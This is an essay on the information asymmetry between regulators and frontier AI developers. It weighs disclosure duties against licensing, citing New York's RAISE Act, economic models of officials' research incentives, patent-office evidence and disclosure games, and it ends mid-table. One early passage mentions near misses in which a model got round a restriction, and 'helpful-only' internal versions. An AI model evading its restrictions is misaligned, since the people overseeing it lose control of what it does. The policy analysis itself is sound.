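# Information asymmetry between regulators and AI developers: disclosure duties or licensing

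## The question and the terms it uses

The companies that build the most capable AI models know things about those models that regulators do not. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a decision knows relevant facts that another lacks. Lawmakers have two broad remedies. Disclosure duties require companies to publish what they know or report it to an authority. Licensing forbids an activity until an official has examined the evidence and given permission. Both have long been used outside AI, for instance disclosure duties in securities markets and licensing in the approval of medicines. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) cites proposals for an AI licence that include a 2017 law review article calling for "An FDA for Algorithms", after the US agency that approves drugs, and the 2023 testimony of OpenAI's chief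 executive, Sam Altman, to a US Senate subcommittee.

### What the developer knows and what the official sees

A developer is a company that trains frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Laws define this class by computing power, revenue or capability. Suppose a developer has finished such a model and plans to release it in two weeks. An official at the responsible authority must decide whether to act, for example by asking for more test results, warning the public or trying to hold back the release.

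The developer knows what went into the training data and what its engineers filtered out. It has the full results of its internal tests, including failed runs. Its staff have probably also worked with the model for some time. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, before or without public release. A company can learn things from it that its tests miss, partly because the internal version often has fewer restrictions. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe how companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and how they can let internal systems change experimental code or start training runs. The developer also has its record of near misses, such as cases where the model got round a restriction and an engineer noticed by chance.

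The official would know much less, even under a fairly demanding law. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would give the official a public report on the model's intended uses with a summary of the developer's risk assessments, but the report need not include anything about training data. The official would also get a periodic summary on internal use, without the test data behind it. Many near misses would never be reported to the official. For example, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, falls outside the Act's definition of a critical safety incident if it harms nobody.

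### Three separate questions

Three questions are easy to confuse. The first is whether public bodies in general under-invest in information, meaning that they gather less than would be best for society, given what it costs and how much it improves decisions. Companies may know more than agencies, or spend more on finding out, without this being true. A company needs detailed knowledge of its model to build it, and an agency that duplicated all of that work would waste public money.

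Another question is whether the general claim, if true, holds for frontier AI in 2026. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the New York office that will receive developers' filings got its first full-time employee only in September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect. That looks like thin staffing for the job, but headcount alone cannot establish under-investment. New York has also opened a research centre, with $55 million in donations and capital, that will evaluate advanced systems and help the office review developers' safety plans, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

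Even if public bodies gather too little information, and frontier AI is a clear case of this, that does not establish whether licensing or disclosure is the better remedy. An agency that lacks information could instead hire engineers, run its own tests or pay outside experts, none of which requires a new disclosure or licensing duty on developers.

Ignorance in government also weakens both remedies. Guha and colleagues point out that an agency can order companies to release everything "relevant" or "material" without understanding in detail how a language model works. But they also argue that a disclosure scheme works well only if the agency has the expertise to identify the information that matters and verify it. Licensing requires more expertise, because the agency must write criteria in advance and then judge each application against them. An official who cannot interpret the evidence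 will wrongly approve some models and wrongly refuse others, or will rely on the applicant's interpretation. If that reliance becomes habitual, it can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator is steered towards the interests of the firms it oversees.

The points so far favour disclosure. The case for licensing rests on the burden of proof, which determines who must produce the evidence and who loses if it is missing. A developer that needs no permission can release a model unless somebody finds a reason to stop it and has the legal power to do so. Under licensing, missing evidence keeps the model off the market. Licensing therefore gives a poorly informed official more power, and gives the developer a reason to inform the official better. Whether that is worth having depends on how the harm from delaying a safe model compares with the harm from releasing a dangerous one, and knowing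 the size of the information gap is not enough to make that comparison.

### Hidden facts, hidden conduct and shared ignorance

Textbooks divide information asymmetry into hidden facts and hidden conduct. A hidden fact exists before the two parties make a deal, as when the seller of a used car knows that the gearbox slips and the buyer does not. Hidden conduct comes after the deal. For example, a driver with full insurance may start leaving the car unlocked, and the insurer has no practical way of watching. Economists call the resulting problems adverse selection and moral hazard, respectively.

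Frontier AI involves both hidden facts and hidden conduct. A test result showing that a finished model gives expert help with a dangerous pathogen is a hidden fact until the developer reports it. Whether the developer keeps to its published safety plan in the months after release is hidden conduct. A regulator can learn a fact from a single report but has to observe conduct repeatedly. Kwon and Casper make a related point about systems that companies use internally. These systems have no release dates to separate one version from the next, and staff can retrain them and connect them to other tools more or less continuously, so an assessment soon describes a system that no longer exists. A licence granted on one date would have the same weakness as a report filed on that date.

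Shared ignorance is a situation in which neither the developer nor the regulator knows the relevant fact, so no duty to disclose can supply it. Guha and colleagues doubt that developers can always say before release what effects a system will have, how likely each is and how serious. Writing in 2024, they found no agreed standard in machine learning research for measuring catastrophic risk. They also note that a model's abilities can grow after release, through further training, better prompting or connection to other software. A regulator might place a model below some danger threshold and learn months later that a new way of prompting lifts it above, which may well surprise the developer as much as the regulator. US securities law makes some allowance for this kind of uncertainty by giving companies a safe harbour for forward-looking statements that later prove wrong.

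A duty to find out, or public money for research, helps with shared ignorance, where neither the developer nor the regulator knows the answer. But this can quickly become a case of information asymmetry if a developer runs the missing test and keeps the result to itself. A duty to disclose would then help.

### Disclosure, registration, licensing and audit

Guha and colleagues sort the main proposals for regulating AI into four kinds and compare them by whether the information becomes public, whether government reviews or approves anything, and whether the duty applies before a system reaches the market.

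| Kind of rule | What it requires | Public information | Government review or approval | Applies before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers or deployers share information about a system with the public | Yes | No | No |
| Registration | Developers or deployers give regulators information about qualifying systems | No | Limited | Yes |
| Licensing | Developers or other entities meet set criteria before certain activities, such as developing or deploying a system | Maybe | Yes | Yes |
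| Audit | Auditors verify that a system complies with regulations, best practices or standards | No | Yes | No |

Guha and colleagues call these entries approximate, and some of them need adjusting for frontier AI. They reserve "disclosure" for publication and treat filing with the government as registration, but recent statutes combine the two. New York, for example, will require large developers to publish a safety plan and send confidential reports to a state office, and classifying two parts of one scheme as different remedies would be odd. In the wider sense that suits these laws, a disclosure duty is a legal duty to publish information or report it to an authority, with no permission needed to proceed. Registration then means only a duty to enter a firm or model on an official list, normally without an official judgment on its safety.

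The timing column separates the categories less well than it seems to, because a disclosure duty can also apply before release. New York developers, for example, must publish their report on a new model before or when they release it. The categories differ more clearly in what happens after the developer provides the documents. Under a disclosure duty the developer may go ahead, whereas licensing forbids an activity until a public authority has reviewed it and given permission. Guha and colleagues describe how this works for new vaccines in the United States. A company submits its preclinical and clinical studies, information about the manufacturer and a draft label to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then waits for permission to sell the vaccine.

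An audit is a check by an outside party of whether a firm's claims are true or its conduct meets a standard. The "yes" under government review is an imperfect fit for audits, because the auditor may be a private firm, and Guha and colleagues warn that such auditors' independence is hard to secure. The results might go to the public, to an authority or only to the company. An audit doesn't delay a release unless another rule makes the release depend on it. Audits are therefore compatible with either remedy, since an auditor can verify what a developer has disclosed or supply part of the evidence for a licence.

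The table has no row for a power to block, which is the legal authority to stop or reverse a release that does not need prior permission. An official with this power can keep a model off the market, as a licensing authority can. Unlike under licensing, the developer can release the model if the official does nothing, and the official has to show grounds for intervening.

A rule's legal label doesn't reliably show whether it is a disclosure duty or a licence. Pesticide makers must "register" their products with the US Environmental Protection Agency, but registration works as a licence because the agency decides whether to allow each product after weighing the costs and benefits of its use. Medical device makers must register with the FDA and list what they sell, and riskier devices can also need its approval before sale. Guha and colleagues add that a disclosure duty can cost so much that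 few companies can afford to comply, in which case it works as a licensing scheme or a ban.

### A hard case: New York's filing rule

One provision of the RAISE Act could be described as disclosure, registration or a licence, depending on which words one reads. It covers large frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. These developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless they have a current "disclosure statement" on file with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They must also pay a share of the office's costs. The department tells them to "register" by January 1, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The provision also works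 as a licence normally does, by banning an activity until the company completes a step with a government office.

In the statement, the developer gives its name and trading names, its addresses, its main owners and three contact persons. A privately held company must list everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more, while a publicly traded company must list only those with at least half. The statement does not have to cover what the model can do or how the developer tested it. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the model gets a new owner or the information changes materially. The office publishes the names of the companies that have filed, without the contact details. The Act sets no standard for accepting a statement and has no provision for refusing one.

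The rule is therefore registration, because the information goes mainly to the office, the duty applies before release and even before development, and no official judges safety. Kwon and Casper observe that New York's registration identifies developers but not their internal systems. The official with two weeks to decide would get little more from the filing than a contact's name.

There is some room for doubt, because the office prescribes the form of the statement, can require further information, and has general authority to make rules. If it rejected a filing as incomplete, the developer would lack the current statement it needs to operate, and the clerical check would become a limited form of approval. But the office would be checking only whether the form was complete, so a developer that fully reported alarming test results would still pass.

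The penalty is also small for a rule that looks like a ban. After notice and a hearing, the office can charge a company $1,000 for each day it goes without a filing. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The state may have other ways to enforce the rule against companies that don't register, but a spokeswoman gave no details of how it would use them, Infobae reported.

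### The law in December 2026

In December 2026 the main American state laws on frontier AI relied on disclosure duties. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, California's SB 53 had been in force since January, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which also required independent audits of compliance, were due to take effect at the start of 2027. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Kwon and Casper note that the European Union's AI Act obligations for general-purpose models had taken effect in August 2025.

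## Why public bodies may invest too little in information

Economists had a reason to expect poorly informed officials long before anyone regulated AI. In "Public Decisions as Public Goods" (1971), Gordon Tullock, an American economist who studied voters, judges and civil servants as people with interests of their own, thought that a well-considered official decision was a public good. Public goods, such as street lighting, benefit everybody whether or not they helped to pay for them, and people left to themselves tend to supply too little of them. Stephenson's *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design* (2011) used Tullock's idea to ask how legal rules affect what officials find out before they decide.

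### The argument in four premises

Stephenson uses "research" broadly. It covers collecting data and reading the scholarly literature, but also consulting outsiders, running a pilot programme or simply thinking harder. The argument has four premises:

1. Research costs the official time and effort.
2. A better decision benefits everyone whom the decision affects.
3. The official receives only a small part of that benefit.
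4. The official carries on with research only while the next hour is worth more to him or her than it costs.

It follows that the official stops at a point where another hour would still be worth more to society than it costs.

Tullock's example was a judge with a hard case. The judge can decide it quickly, but being sure of the right answer takes far longer. The extra time is the judge's own, while the benefit of a better ruling goes mostly to other people.

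Stephenson argues that even dedicated officials who care deeply about good decisions are likely to gather too little information. A slightly better health care law might help millions of people a little. A conscientious legislator counts more of that total benefit than a cynical one, but still not all of it. Stephenson adds that when several officials share responsibility for a decision, each may leave the research to the others.

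Officials still shouldn't try to find out everything. Stephenson remarks that nobody would want legislators to spend the whole gross domestic product on studying a health care bill. They should stop when the benefit to society of a little more research would only equal its cost. Research also has no value if no possible finding would change the decision, and Stephenson concedes that this may be true of some political questions on which people have already made up their minds.

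Officials give something up to do research even when they do it at work, though this premise is the easiest to doubt. Tullock's judge gives up leisure, but an engineer at a regulatory agency runs tests in paid working hours, with equipment that taxpayers bought. Stephenson points out that research still competes for time with an official's other tasks, which may be more rewarding to the official even when the research matters more to society. An AI official who spends a month trying to reproduce one of a developer's test results has a month less to answer questions from legislators, who will notice the difference.

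### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the shortfall arises. Suppose that research effort e produces 100√e of value for society and costs e. Returns diminish, since four times the effort produces only twice the value. One more unit of effort adds about 50/√e of value and costs 1. Society does best when the two are equal, which happens at an effort of 2,500.

Now suppose an official bears the whole cost but counts only a share s of the value. The official stops adding effort when s × 50/√e equals 1, so effort e is 2,500s².

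| Share of the value that the official counts | Effort | Value to society | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 50% | 625 | 2,500 | 1,875 |
| 10% | 25 | 500 | 475 |

An official who counts half the value of research does a quarter of the ideal amount, and one who counts a tenth does a hundredth. At an effort of 25, another unit of effort would bring society about ten times what it costs.

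However, the loss to society is smaller than the drop in effort. The official who counts half the value still delivers three-quarters of the possible net gain, because in this example the earliest research is the most useful. A regulator could therefore spend far less than the ideal amount and make decisions that are only somewhat worse. This depends on the shape of the curve. If a dangerous ability of an AI model showed up only after months of testing, the first weeks would be worth very little, and an official who stopped early would lose nearly all of the possible gain.

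If the official bears only a share c of the cost, the stopping point becomes 2,500(s/c)². An official who counts a tenth of the value and bears a tenth of the cost therefore does the right amount of research. Officials under-invest only when their share of the benefit is smaller than their share of the cost, and Stephenson believes that it typically is.

### Pay, punishment, budgets and staff

One remedy is to pay officials for doing more research or making better decisions, or to fine or dismiss them for doing too little. Much of the economic literature on private firms deals with such contracts, but Stephenson gives several reasons why they may work badly in government. It is often impossible to see how much research an official has done, and the quality of a decision with long-term effects may stay unclear for years. An official who let a risky AI model through without checking, and was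 lucky, looks just like one who checked carefully.

Officials may also doubt that they would get the bonus, since nobody can easily tell whether the government has kept its promise. The public cannot collectively negotiate an employment contract, and existing pay rules for judges and civil servants leave little room for performance pay. Lawmakers could change those rules, but the rules may serve other useful purposes.

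A bigger budget makes it easier for the official to do research. Stephenson cites some suggestive evidence from American law enforcement, where large budget increases in the early 1970s and early 1990s led to a greater rise in prosecutions than in arrests. This may be because the authorities gathered more evidence in each case. But a bigger budget doesn't change the official's interests, so some of the money will go to activities that the official values more than society does.

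Agencies also need legislatures to fund their staff. In a passage from his 1971 article that DBx (2017) reproduced on the blog Cafe Hayek, Tullock argues that a voter has very little reason to become well informed, because a single vote hardly affects the result and a mistaken one does the voter almost no harm. If so, few voters will notice when an agency lacks the staff to understand what it regulates, and a legislature gains little by paying for more staff.

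The remaining option is to choose different people. More capable staff find research easier, and public-spirited staff care more about its results, but Stephenson warns that these may not be the same people. He also describes a trade-off between competence and loyalty, which the Chinese Communists called "red versus expert". The people who can learn most easily often have different goals from those who hire them. An AI authority probably faces this problem acutely, since many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them.

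### How procedure changes what an agency learns

Legal rules can also change what an official gains by knowing more. Stephenson defines this gain as the difference between the results the official expects with and without the research. Stephenson's earlier paper, *Bureaucratic Decision Costs and Endogenous Agency Expertise* (2007), analyzes in detail one case where a legal rule changes this gain. Expertise is "endogenous" in that it depends on the agency's own choices.

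In the model, an agency decides whether to adopt a regulation, such as a ban on asbestos. It doesn't know the ban's net benefit, but it can pay for research that may reveal it. Research with a higher chance of success costs more. Adopting the ban also has an "enactment cost", for example because a court requires a long written justification. Stephenson proves that raising this cost makes the agency invest more in research if it would adopt the ban without further information, and less if it would not.

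The reason is that information is worth having only if it might change a decision. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the ban would be worth 100 to the agency if asbestos is as harmful as feared and minus 60 if it is not, and that the two cases are equally likely. The average is 20, so an uninformed agency would adopt the ban. An informed agency would adopt it only if asbestos is as harmful as feared, and would get 50 on average. Knowing the truth is therefore worth 50 minus 20, or 30.

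If the enactment cost rises from zero to 20, the uninformed agency expects to gain nothing from the ban. The informed agency still gains 80 half the time, or 40 on average, so learning the truth is now worth 40. If the cost rises further to 50, the uninformed agency doesn't ban asbestos and the informed agency gains 50 half the time, so learning the truth is worth only 25. The agency has most to gain from research when the cost equals the average benefit, because without research banning and not banning then look equally good.

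An agency bears more of the cost of research than the legislature or court that oversees it, so the overseer would like it to do more research. The overseer might therefore want to make it harder or easier for the agency to act, even when the two agree about regulation. If both lean towards regulating, the overseer should make action a little harder. If both lean against, it should make action easier, which it could do with a legal presumption that action is necessary, obliging the agency to justify doing nothing.

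An AI authority that would allow a release unless it learned something alarming resembles the agency that leaves asbestos alone. Requiring extra hearings and paperwork before it could intervene would give it less reason to investigate. A presumption in favour of intervening would give it more reason, unless the presumption were so strong that the authority would intervene without investigating. This result assumes a much simplified agency that learns either the whole truth or nothing, and an overseer that can commit in advance to how difficult it is for the agency to act.

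### Whether private firms do better

Tullock contrasted voters with car buyers. A car buyer pays for the car and suffers from a bad choice, and so has good reason to put the right amount of effort into finding the best one. A company that studies what its product can do for customers is in a similar position, because it profits from what it learns.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, observed that a business learns about demand and production in its field as a by-product of its ordinary work, while outsiders must make a special effort to learn the same things. An AI developer's staff learn about a new model in this way when the company deploys it internally.

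Knowledge of risk is different, because a product can harm people who neither made it nor bought it. If a firm would bear a tenth of the damage from an accident, through lawsuits and lost customers, it has the same incentive to study the risk as an official who counts a tenth of the value of a good decision. In the worked example, both stop at an effort of 25. The firm may also have reasons not to disclose what it finds.

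Arrow's main argument gives another reason to expect private firms to do too little research. Passing on information usually costs very little, so once it exists, society gains most if everyone can use it for free. But a firm that gives its findings away earns nothing from them. Selling them is also difficult, because any buyer can reproduce the information cheaply. Buyers also can't tell what the information is worth before seeing it, and by then they have no need to pay.

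Patents solve only part of the problem. Arrow imagines that elaborate tests show that a metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that reason benefits from the tests and should pay for them. So should a second inventor who examines related metals because of the discovery, and anyone who benefits from the second inventor's results. No workable patent law could collect all these payments. Arrow concludes that a free enterprise economy will under-invest in research, most of all in basic research, whose results are used mainly in further research.

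Arrow was writing about inventions, but a reliable method of testing AI models for dangerous abilities would have the same properties. A developer that paid to work one out would help its competitors, its regulators and the public, but could charge few of them for it.

The claim that public bodies under-invest in information relative to private firms is therefore more plausible for some kinds of knowledge than for others. Firms probably invest closer to the right amount in learning what their products can do and what customers will pay for them. There are good theoretical reasons to expect both firms and public bodies to invest too little in learning about harm to outsiders, but no theoretical way to tell whose shortfall is larger.

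Arrow thought that government or another nonprofit body would have to finance research for investment to be optimal. But he saw that this left open how much to spend and how to spend it well, and noted that someone would need to examine the motives behind government decisions. He cited the economist Charles Hitch, who had argued that governments are biased against risky projects. Nine years later, Tullock's article gave a more general reason to worry about officials' motives.

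### Over-investment, mission and reputation

Some agencies may do too much research. Stephenson accepts that further study can be harmful when it prolongs a bad state of affairs, which he calls "paralysis by analysis". He writes that the US Environmental Protection Agency should study climate change before it imposes aggressive limits on carbon dioxide, but that once it is confident enough that something needs to be done, looking for an even better rule eventually stops being worthwhile.

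Public bodies can also invest too much when somebody else bears part of the cost. In the worked example, an official who counts the whole value but bears only half the cost would put in an effort of 10,000, four times the ideal. The research would cost exactly as much as it was worth, so society would gain nothing. Stephenson thinks under-investment is more common, but he bases this on reasoning about incentives rather than on measurements.

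Another objection is that many officials care deeply about the policies they work on and want to know whether they are right. In *Slackers and Zealots*, Gailmard and Patty (2007) modelled a bureaucracy with two kinds of official: zealots, who care about the results of policy, and slackers, who care only about material rewards. Either kind can study a policy area in depth, but much of that knowledge is worth less outside the agency. Officials who make the effort therefore risk wasting it if they lose their jobs or have to use what they learned for policies they dislike.

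Job security reduces that risk. The reward is discretion, the freedom to choose a policy within set limits, which only zealots value. When a legislature offers both, the model has an outcome in which zealots acquire expertise and stay for their whole careers, while slackers do neither. If either job security or discretion is missing, nobody acquires expertise. To get this expertise, the legislature has to accept some politicisation, because the experts use their discretion to move policy towards their own preferences. No outcome of the model includes neutral experts who faithfully carry out the legislature's wishes.

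Some evidence supports the link between politics and expertise. Richardson surveyed US federal executives and found that those who saw their agency as politicised were more likely to leave and less likely to do things that build policy expertise. The causation could partly run the other way, since people already planning to leave may view their agency more harshly. In *What research tells us about politicization and state capacity*, Moynihan describes historical research showing that the US Post Office performed better after the civil service system was introduced because fewer staff left, especially in election years.

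Expertise in frontier AI differs from the kind in this model because private companies will pay well for it. Gailmard and Patty point out that the wider job market already rewards people for learning portable skills. An AI authority may therefore have more trouble keeping experts than finding people with a reason to learn. Bertelli (2013), in *Policy Influence, Agency-Specific Expertise, and Exit in the Federal Service*, found that US federal executives with other job options were more inclined to leave, unless they had invested heavily in knowledge specific to their agency. Executives were also more inclined to leave when their agency's senior executives had little influence over policy.

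Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) modelled how pay and promotion rules can make up for the lack of performance contracts in government. They concluded that such rules can encourage motivated officials to invest in expertise but only partly solve the problem, and that agencies whose expertise has private value need quite different rules. An authority that copied an ordinary government department's personnel rules might therefore lose its best engineers.

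Agencies as a whole can also have reasons to be well informed. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter describes how the FDA cultivated a reputation for competence and vigilance, which became the main source of its power and also limited what it could do. He said in Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010) that the public finds this reputation compelling because people believe the agency has kept them safe and generally "gets it right". An agency with such a reputation has a lot to lose from a mistake made in ignorance, so it has reason to take more of the benefit of research into account.

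It is hard to know how far this generalises. *Drug Kingpin*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, praised the book as history but found it less useful on "what makes regulators tick". The FDA also built its reputation over decades, whereas a new AI office doesn't yet have one to protect.

### When firms pay for the research

A regulator can be well informed without doing much research itself. In drug approval, the manufacturer pays for the clinical trials and the FDA judges the results, so the agency's research spending is a poor guide to how much it knows. This arrangement can be sensible even for a well-funded agency, since the company already has the product, the staff and the data.

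Tai (2013), in *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators*, gives a less obvious reason for leaving decisions to regulators. In his model, a company chooses how much effort to put into research that bears on a decision. With no effort, the result is as reliable as a coin toss, and it becomes steadily more accurate as effort increases. If Congress reviewed drug applications itself, Tai suggests, a company could produce evidence barely favourable enough for approval. The FDA might insist on stronger evidence, perhaps because its unelected officials feel less pressure from people waiting for new treatments. The company then has to do better research, and the decision is more likely to be right.

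The standard can also be so high that the company would rather give up than do the research, and the agency would learn nothing. Tai's model assumes that the company can withhold its results but cannot fake them, and that the agency understands whatever it receives. Both assumptions are doubtful for frontier AI. Letting firms pay for research means the regulator has to do less of its own, but it still needs the expertise to check the firms' work, as Guha and colleagues argued of disclosure schemes.

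### Evidence from patent examination

There is limited direct evidence that public bodies gather too little information. The best measurement comes from patent examination, a field far from AI safety. *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2019) examines whether US Patent Office examiners get enough time to decide if an invention deserves a patent. It reports that examiners spend an average of eighteen hours on an application, during which they must search for earlier inventions, write any rejection and respond to the applicant's arguments.

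The study relies on an office rule that gives examiners fewer hours for each application after certain promotions. For AI inventions, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at one of the junior grades to 23.4 at a senior one. Frakes and Wasserman collected data on all 3.9 million applications for ordinary patents from 2001 to 2017. They compared the same examiners' decisions at different grades, adjusting for experience, technology and year. The office assigns applications largely at random within each technical unit, so senior examiners don't systematically receive better inventions.

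Examiners granted more patents as their time per application fell, and the additional patents seem to have been weaker. Among US patents whose owners also applied in Europe and Japan, the foreign offices' approval rate was about 7 percentage points lower when the American examiner held the senior grade. Applications handled at that grade also ended up in lawsuits 1.78 times as often as those handled at the junior grade.

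Frakes and Wasserman then estimated that doubling examiners' time would lead the office to grant 27% fewer patents and spend about $660 million more a year on examiners. The yearly savings would be $491 million on lawsuits, $112 million on challenges before the office's own tribunal and $301 million on applicants' attorneys. These savings total $904 million, so by these estimates the office invests too little in information.

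The net benefit is uncertain. Without the savings on attorneys, the benefits come to $603 million, which is less than the cost. The yearly saving on lawsuits, $572 million before discounting, could be anywhere from $432 million to $2.3 billion, depending on the sums assumed to be at stake. But the total leaves out the harm that invalid patents do to later inventors and consumers, which Frakes and Wasserman did not put a dollar value on.

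Their title is a reply to "Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office", a 2001 article by the law professor Mark Lemley. According to a review on Jotwell, a site for reviews of legal scholarship, Lemley argued that only a minority of patents are ever licensed or litigated, so it makes sense to save thorough scrutiny for the few that turn out to be valuable. Some of his numbers were rough guesses. He assumed that doubling examiners' time would reduce both the number of patents and the cost of litigation by 10%, whereas Frakes and Wasserman estimate reductions of 27% and 44%.

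Some dispute the premise that the patent office grants too many bad patents. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) called the conclusions about examiners' time "seemingly innocuous" but described the premise as very damaging to the American patent system. If examiners with more time also rejected many good inventions, the benefit to society would be smaller than the savings on lawsuits suggest.

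The study is decent evidence that one agency under-invests in information, but it doesn't confirm Tullock's explanation. The Patent Office sets the hours, so its examiners aren't stopping early for their own convenience. The study also doesn't compare the office with private firms. Lemley's case for ignorance also depends on volume, since the office receives 300,000 to 500,000 applications a year and most of the resulting patents never matter. An authority for frontier AI deals with a small number of developers and models, any of which might matter a great deal, so it would be harder for it to justify ignorance as a way to save money.

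## Why firms withhold information and how regulators obtain it

In the 1990s David Kessler, then head of the FDA, wanted to find out whether cigarette makers were adding nicotine to their products. His laboratories tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times and learned nothing useful. He learned far more from informants inside the industry and from patent applications in which tobacco companies had promoted their methods of controlling nicotine levels. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004) recount this episode in *Seeking Truth for Power* and argue that a regulator should repeat a firm's own research only as a last resort. If so, regulators need to understand why firms withhold information and what might lead them to disclose it.

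### The unravelling argument

Under some conditions, firms will disclose information even when they have no duty to. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed what he called a persuasion game, in which an interested party, such as a salesman facing a customer or a regulated firm facing its regulator, chooses which facts to give to a decision-maker. The salesman can withhold any fact but cannot lie, perhaps because the customer can check what he says, and disclosure costs him nothing. Milgrom proved that under these conditions the salesman will disclose everything that matters to the decision, and credited essentially the same argument to the economist Sanford Grossman.

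Suppose four firms have safety levels of 1, 2, 3 and 4, where 4 is the safest. Each firm knows its own level and wants to look as safe as possible. The regulator knows only that there is one firm at each level, and assumes that any silent firm is as safe as the average silent firm.

If nobody speaks, the average is 2.5. Firms 3 and 4 are better than that, so both speak. That leaves only firms 1 and 2 silent, with an average of 1.5, so firm 2 speaks too. Firm 1 has nothing to gain from speaking, but its silence now identifies it. Economists call this process unravelling. In practice, the firms don't have to go through these rounds, since each can work out the result in advance.

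The regulator's attitude drives the result. Milgrom describes it as "extreme skepticism": the decision-maker assumes that a firm withholds only what is very unfavourable.

### Why firms stay silent anyway

Disclosure usually burdens a firm, which may have to prepare evidence or reveal something useful to its competitors. If disclosing left a firm worse off by the equivalent of 0.6 points of safety, firms 3 and 4 would still disclose, but firm 2 would not, because it would end up with 1.4 by disclosing and 1.5 by keeping quiet. The regulator could then no longer tell firms 1 and 2 apart.

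Silence is also weaker evidence of poor safety when a firm might not have tested its product. Suppose there are eight firms, two at each safety level from 1 to 4, and only one of each pair has tested its product. The tested firms at levels 3 and 4 publish their results. The other six are silent, and their average safety is about 2.17. A tested firm at level 2 therefore does better by staying silent, because observers can't distinguish it from the untested firms. The untested firms are underrated as a group, because their true average is 2.5.

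Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, find the same pattern in a more general model. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* extends the point to witnesses, such as former US attorney general Alberto Gonzales, whose listeners are unsure of both the facts and how much the witness knows. This uncertainty is probably the most serious problem for frontier AI, because a developer that says nothing about a dangerous ability may have found it or may never have looked.

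Unravelling also needs an audience that reacts. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, ran an experiment in which people could hand over decisions to one of ten AI systems. When many systems were poor and participants knew nothing about the quality of individual ones, they relied on AI too much. With full information, they avoided the poor systems but handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about 20% compared with handing over everything. If buyers in general trust unknown products too much and products they know are good too little, a firm with a good product gains less by disclosing, and a firm with a bad one loses less by keeping quiet.

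The participants were choosing for themselves, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about officials. Officials need legal power to act on a suspicion, whereas a buyer can refuse to buy. Developers who can release models without permission may therefore lose little by making an official suspicious.

Even an official who reacts correctly may not have time to read everything. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the customer can take in only a limited number of facts, and the salesman reports the best ones. If a developer had twenty test results and the official could study only five, the developer would hand over the five most reassuring. A sceptical official would assume that the other fifteen were no better than the worst of those five, but would not know how much worse they were.

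### The collective silence of an industry

Firms also keep quiet because a fact that one firm reveals can lead to a rule for the whole industry, and the firm cannot take the disclosure back. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson therefore treat silence as a collective good, which benefits every firm in the industry but lasts only while all of them maintain it. Unlike most public goods, silence takes no work to supply.

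Suppose five firms know of a hazard in a method they all use. If any of them tells the regulator, a stricter rule will follow and cost each firm 10. The regulator offers goodwill worth 5, perhaps quicker answers to routine questions. A firm that reports the hazard would still lose 5 overall, so none does. If the regulator instead offers favourable treatment worth 12, such as a rule designed around technology the firm already uses, the firm gains 2 overall by reporting, while the other four lose 10 each.

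A firm can be led to disclose information merely by suspecting that another firm will. If silence is worth 10 to the firm, it expects to lose that 10 anyway, so it is better off talking even if the goodwill it earns is worth only 5. In an example from Coglianese and colleagues, two firms receive 10 each if both keep quiet, but the second receives 11 if it alone talks. The first firm foresees that the second will talk, so it talks too, and the first ends up with 4 and the second with 6.

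To keep their industry silent, firms may retaliate against a competitor that talks to regulators by excluding it from their trade association or leaking damaging information about it. A former vice president of a large retail company told Coglianese and colleagues that after it cooperated with regulators, competitors sometimes tried to hold up its new construction. If retribution does a firm harm worth 4, favourable treatment worth 12 is no longer enough to persuade it to talk.

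### How regulators break the silence

Regulators can look for a firm with less to lose. If the stricter rule would cost one of the five firms only 3, goodwill worth 5 would outweigh that cost. In the 1970s, makers of aerosol products jointly opposed a ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), propellant gases that damage the ozone layer. But S.C. Johnson announced that it would stop using them, which showed officials that a ban was feasible. The company had developed water-based propellants twenty years earlier and used CFCs in only a small part of its product range.

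Employees may not share their firm's interest in withholding information, but they risk their jobs if they disclose it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission prohibits nuclear facilities from punishing staff who report violations, and bans settlement agreements that would stop staff from talking to the commission.

The other strategy is to change what firms gain or lose by disclosing information. A regulator can threaten penalties for silence or offer rewards for information. It can also convince the industry, perhaps by bluffing, that it will regulate with or without the facts. Firms may then share what they know to get a more sensible rule.

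Coglianese and colleagues rate six tactics by how well they serve each strategy. The ratings are their own judgments, not measurements.

| Tactic | Example | Finding a willing source | Creating a reason to talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a decision depend on disclosure | Drug companies submit trial data to get approval | Medium | Low |
| Legal duty to report or allow access | Chemical companies report toxicity studies | Low | High |
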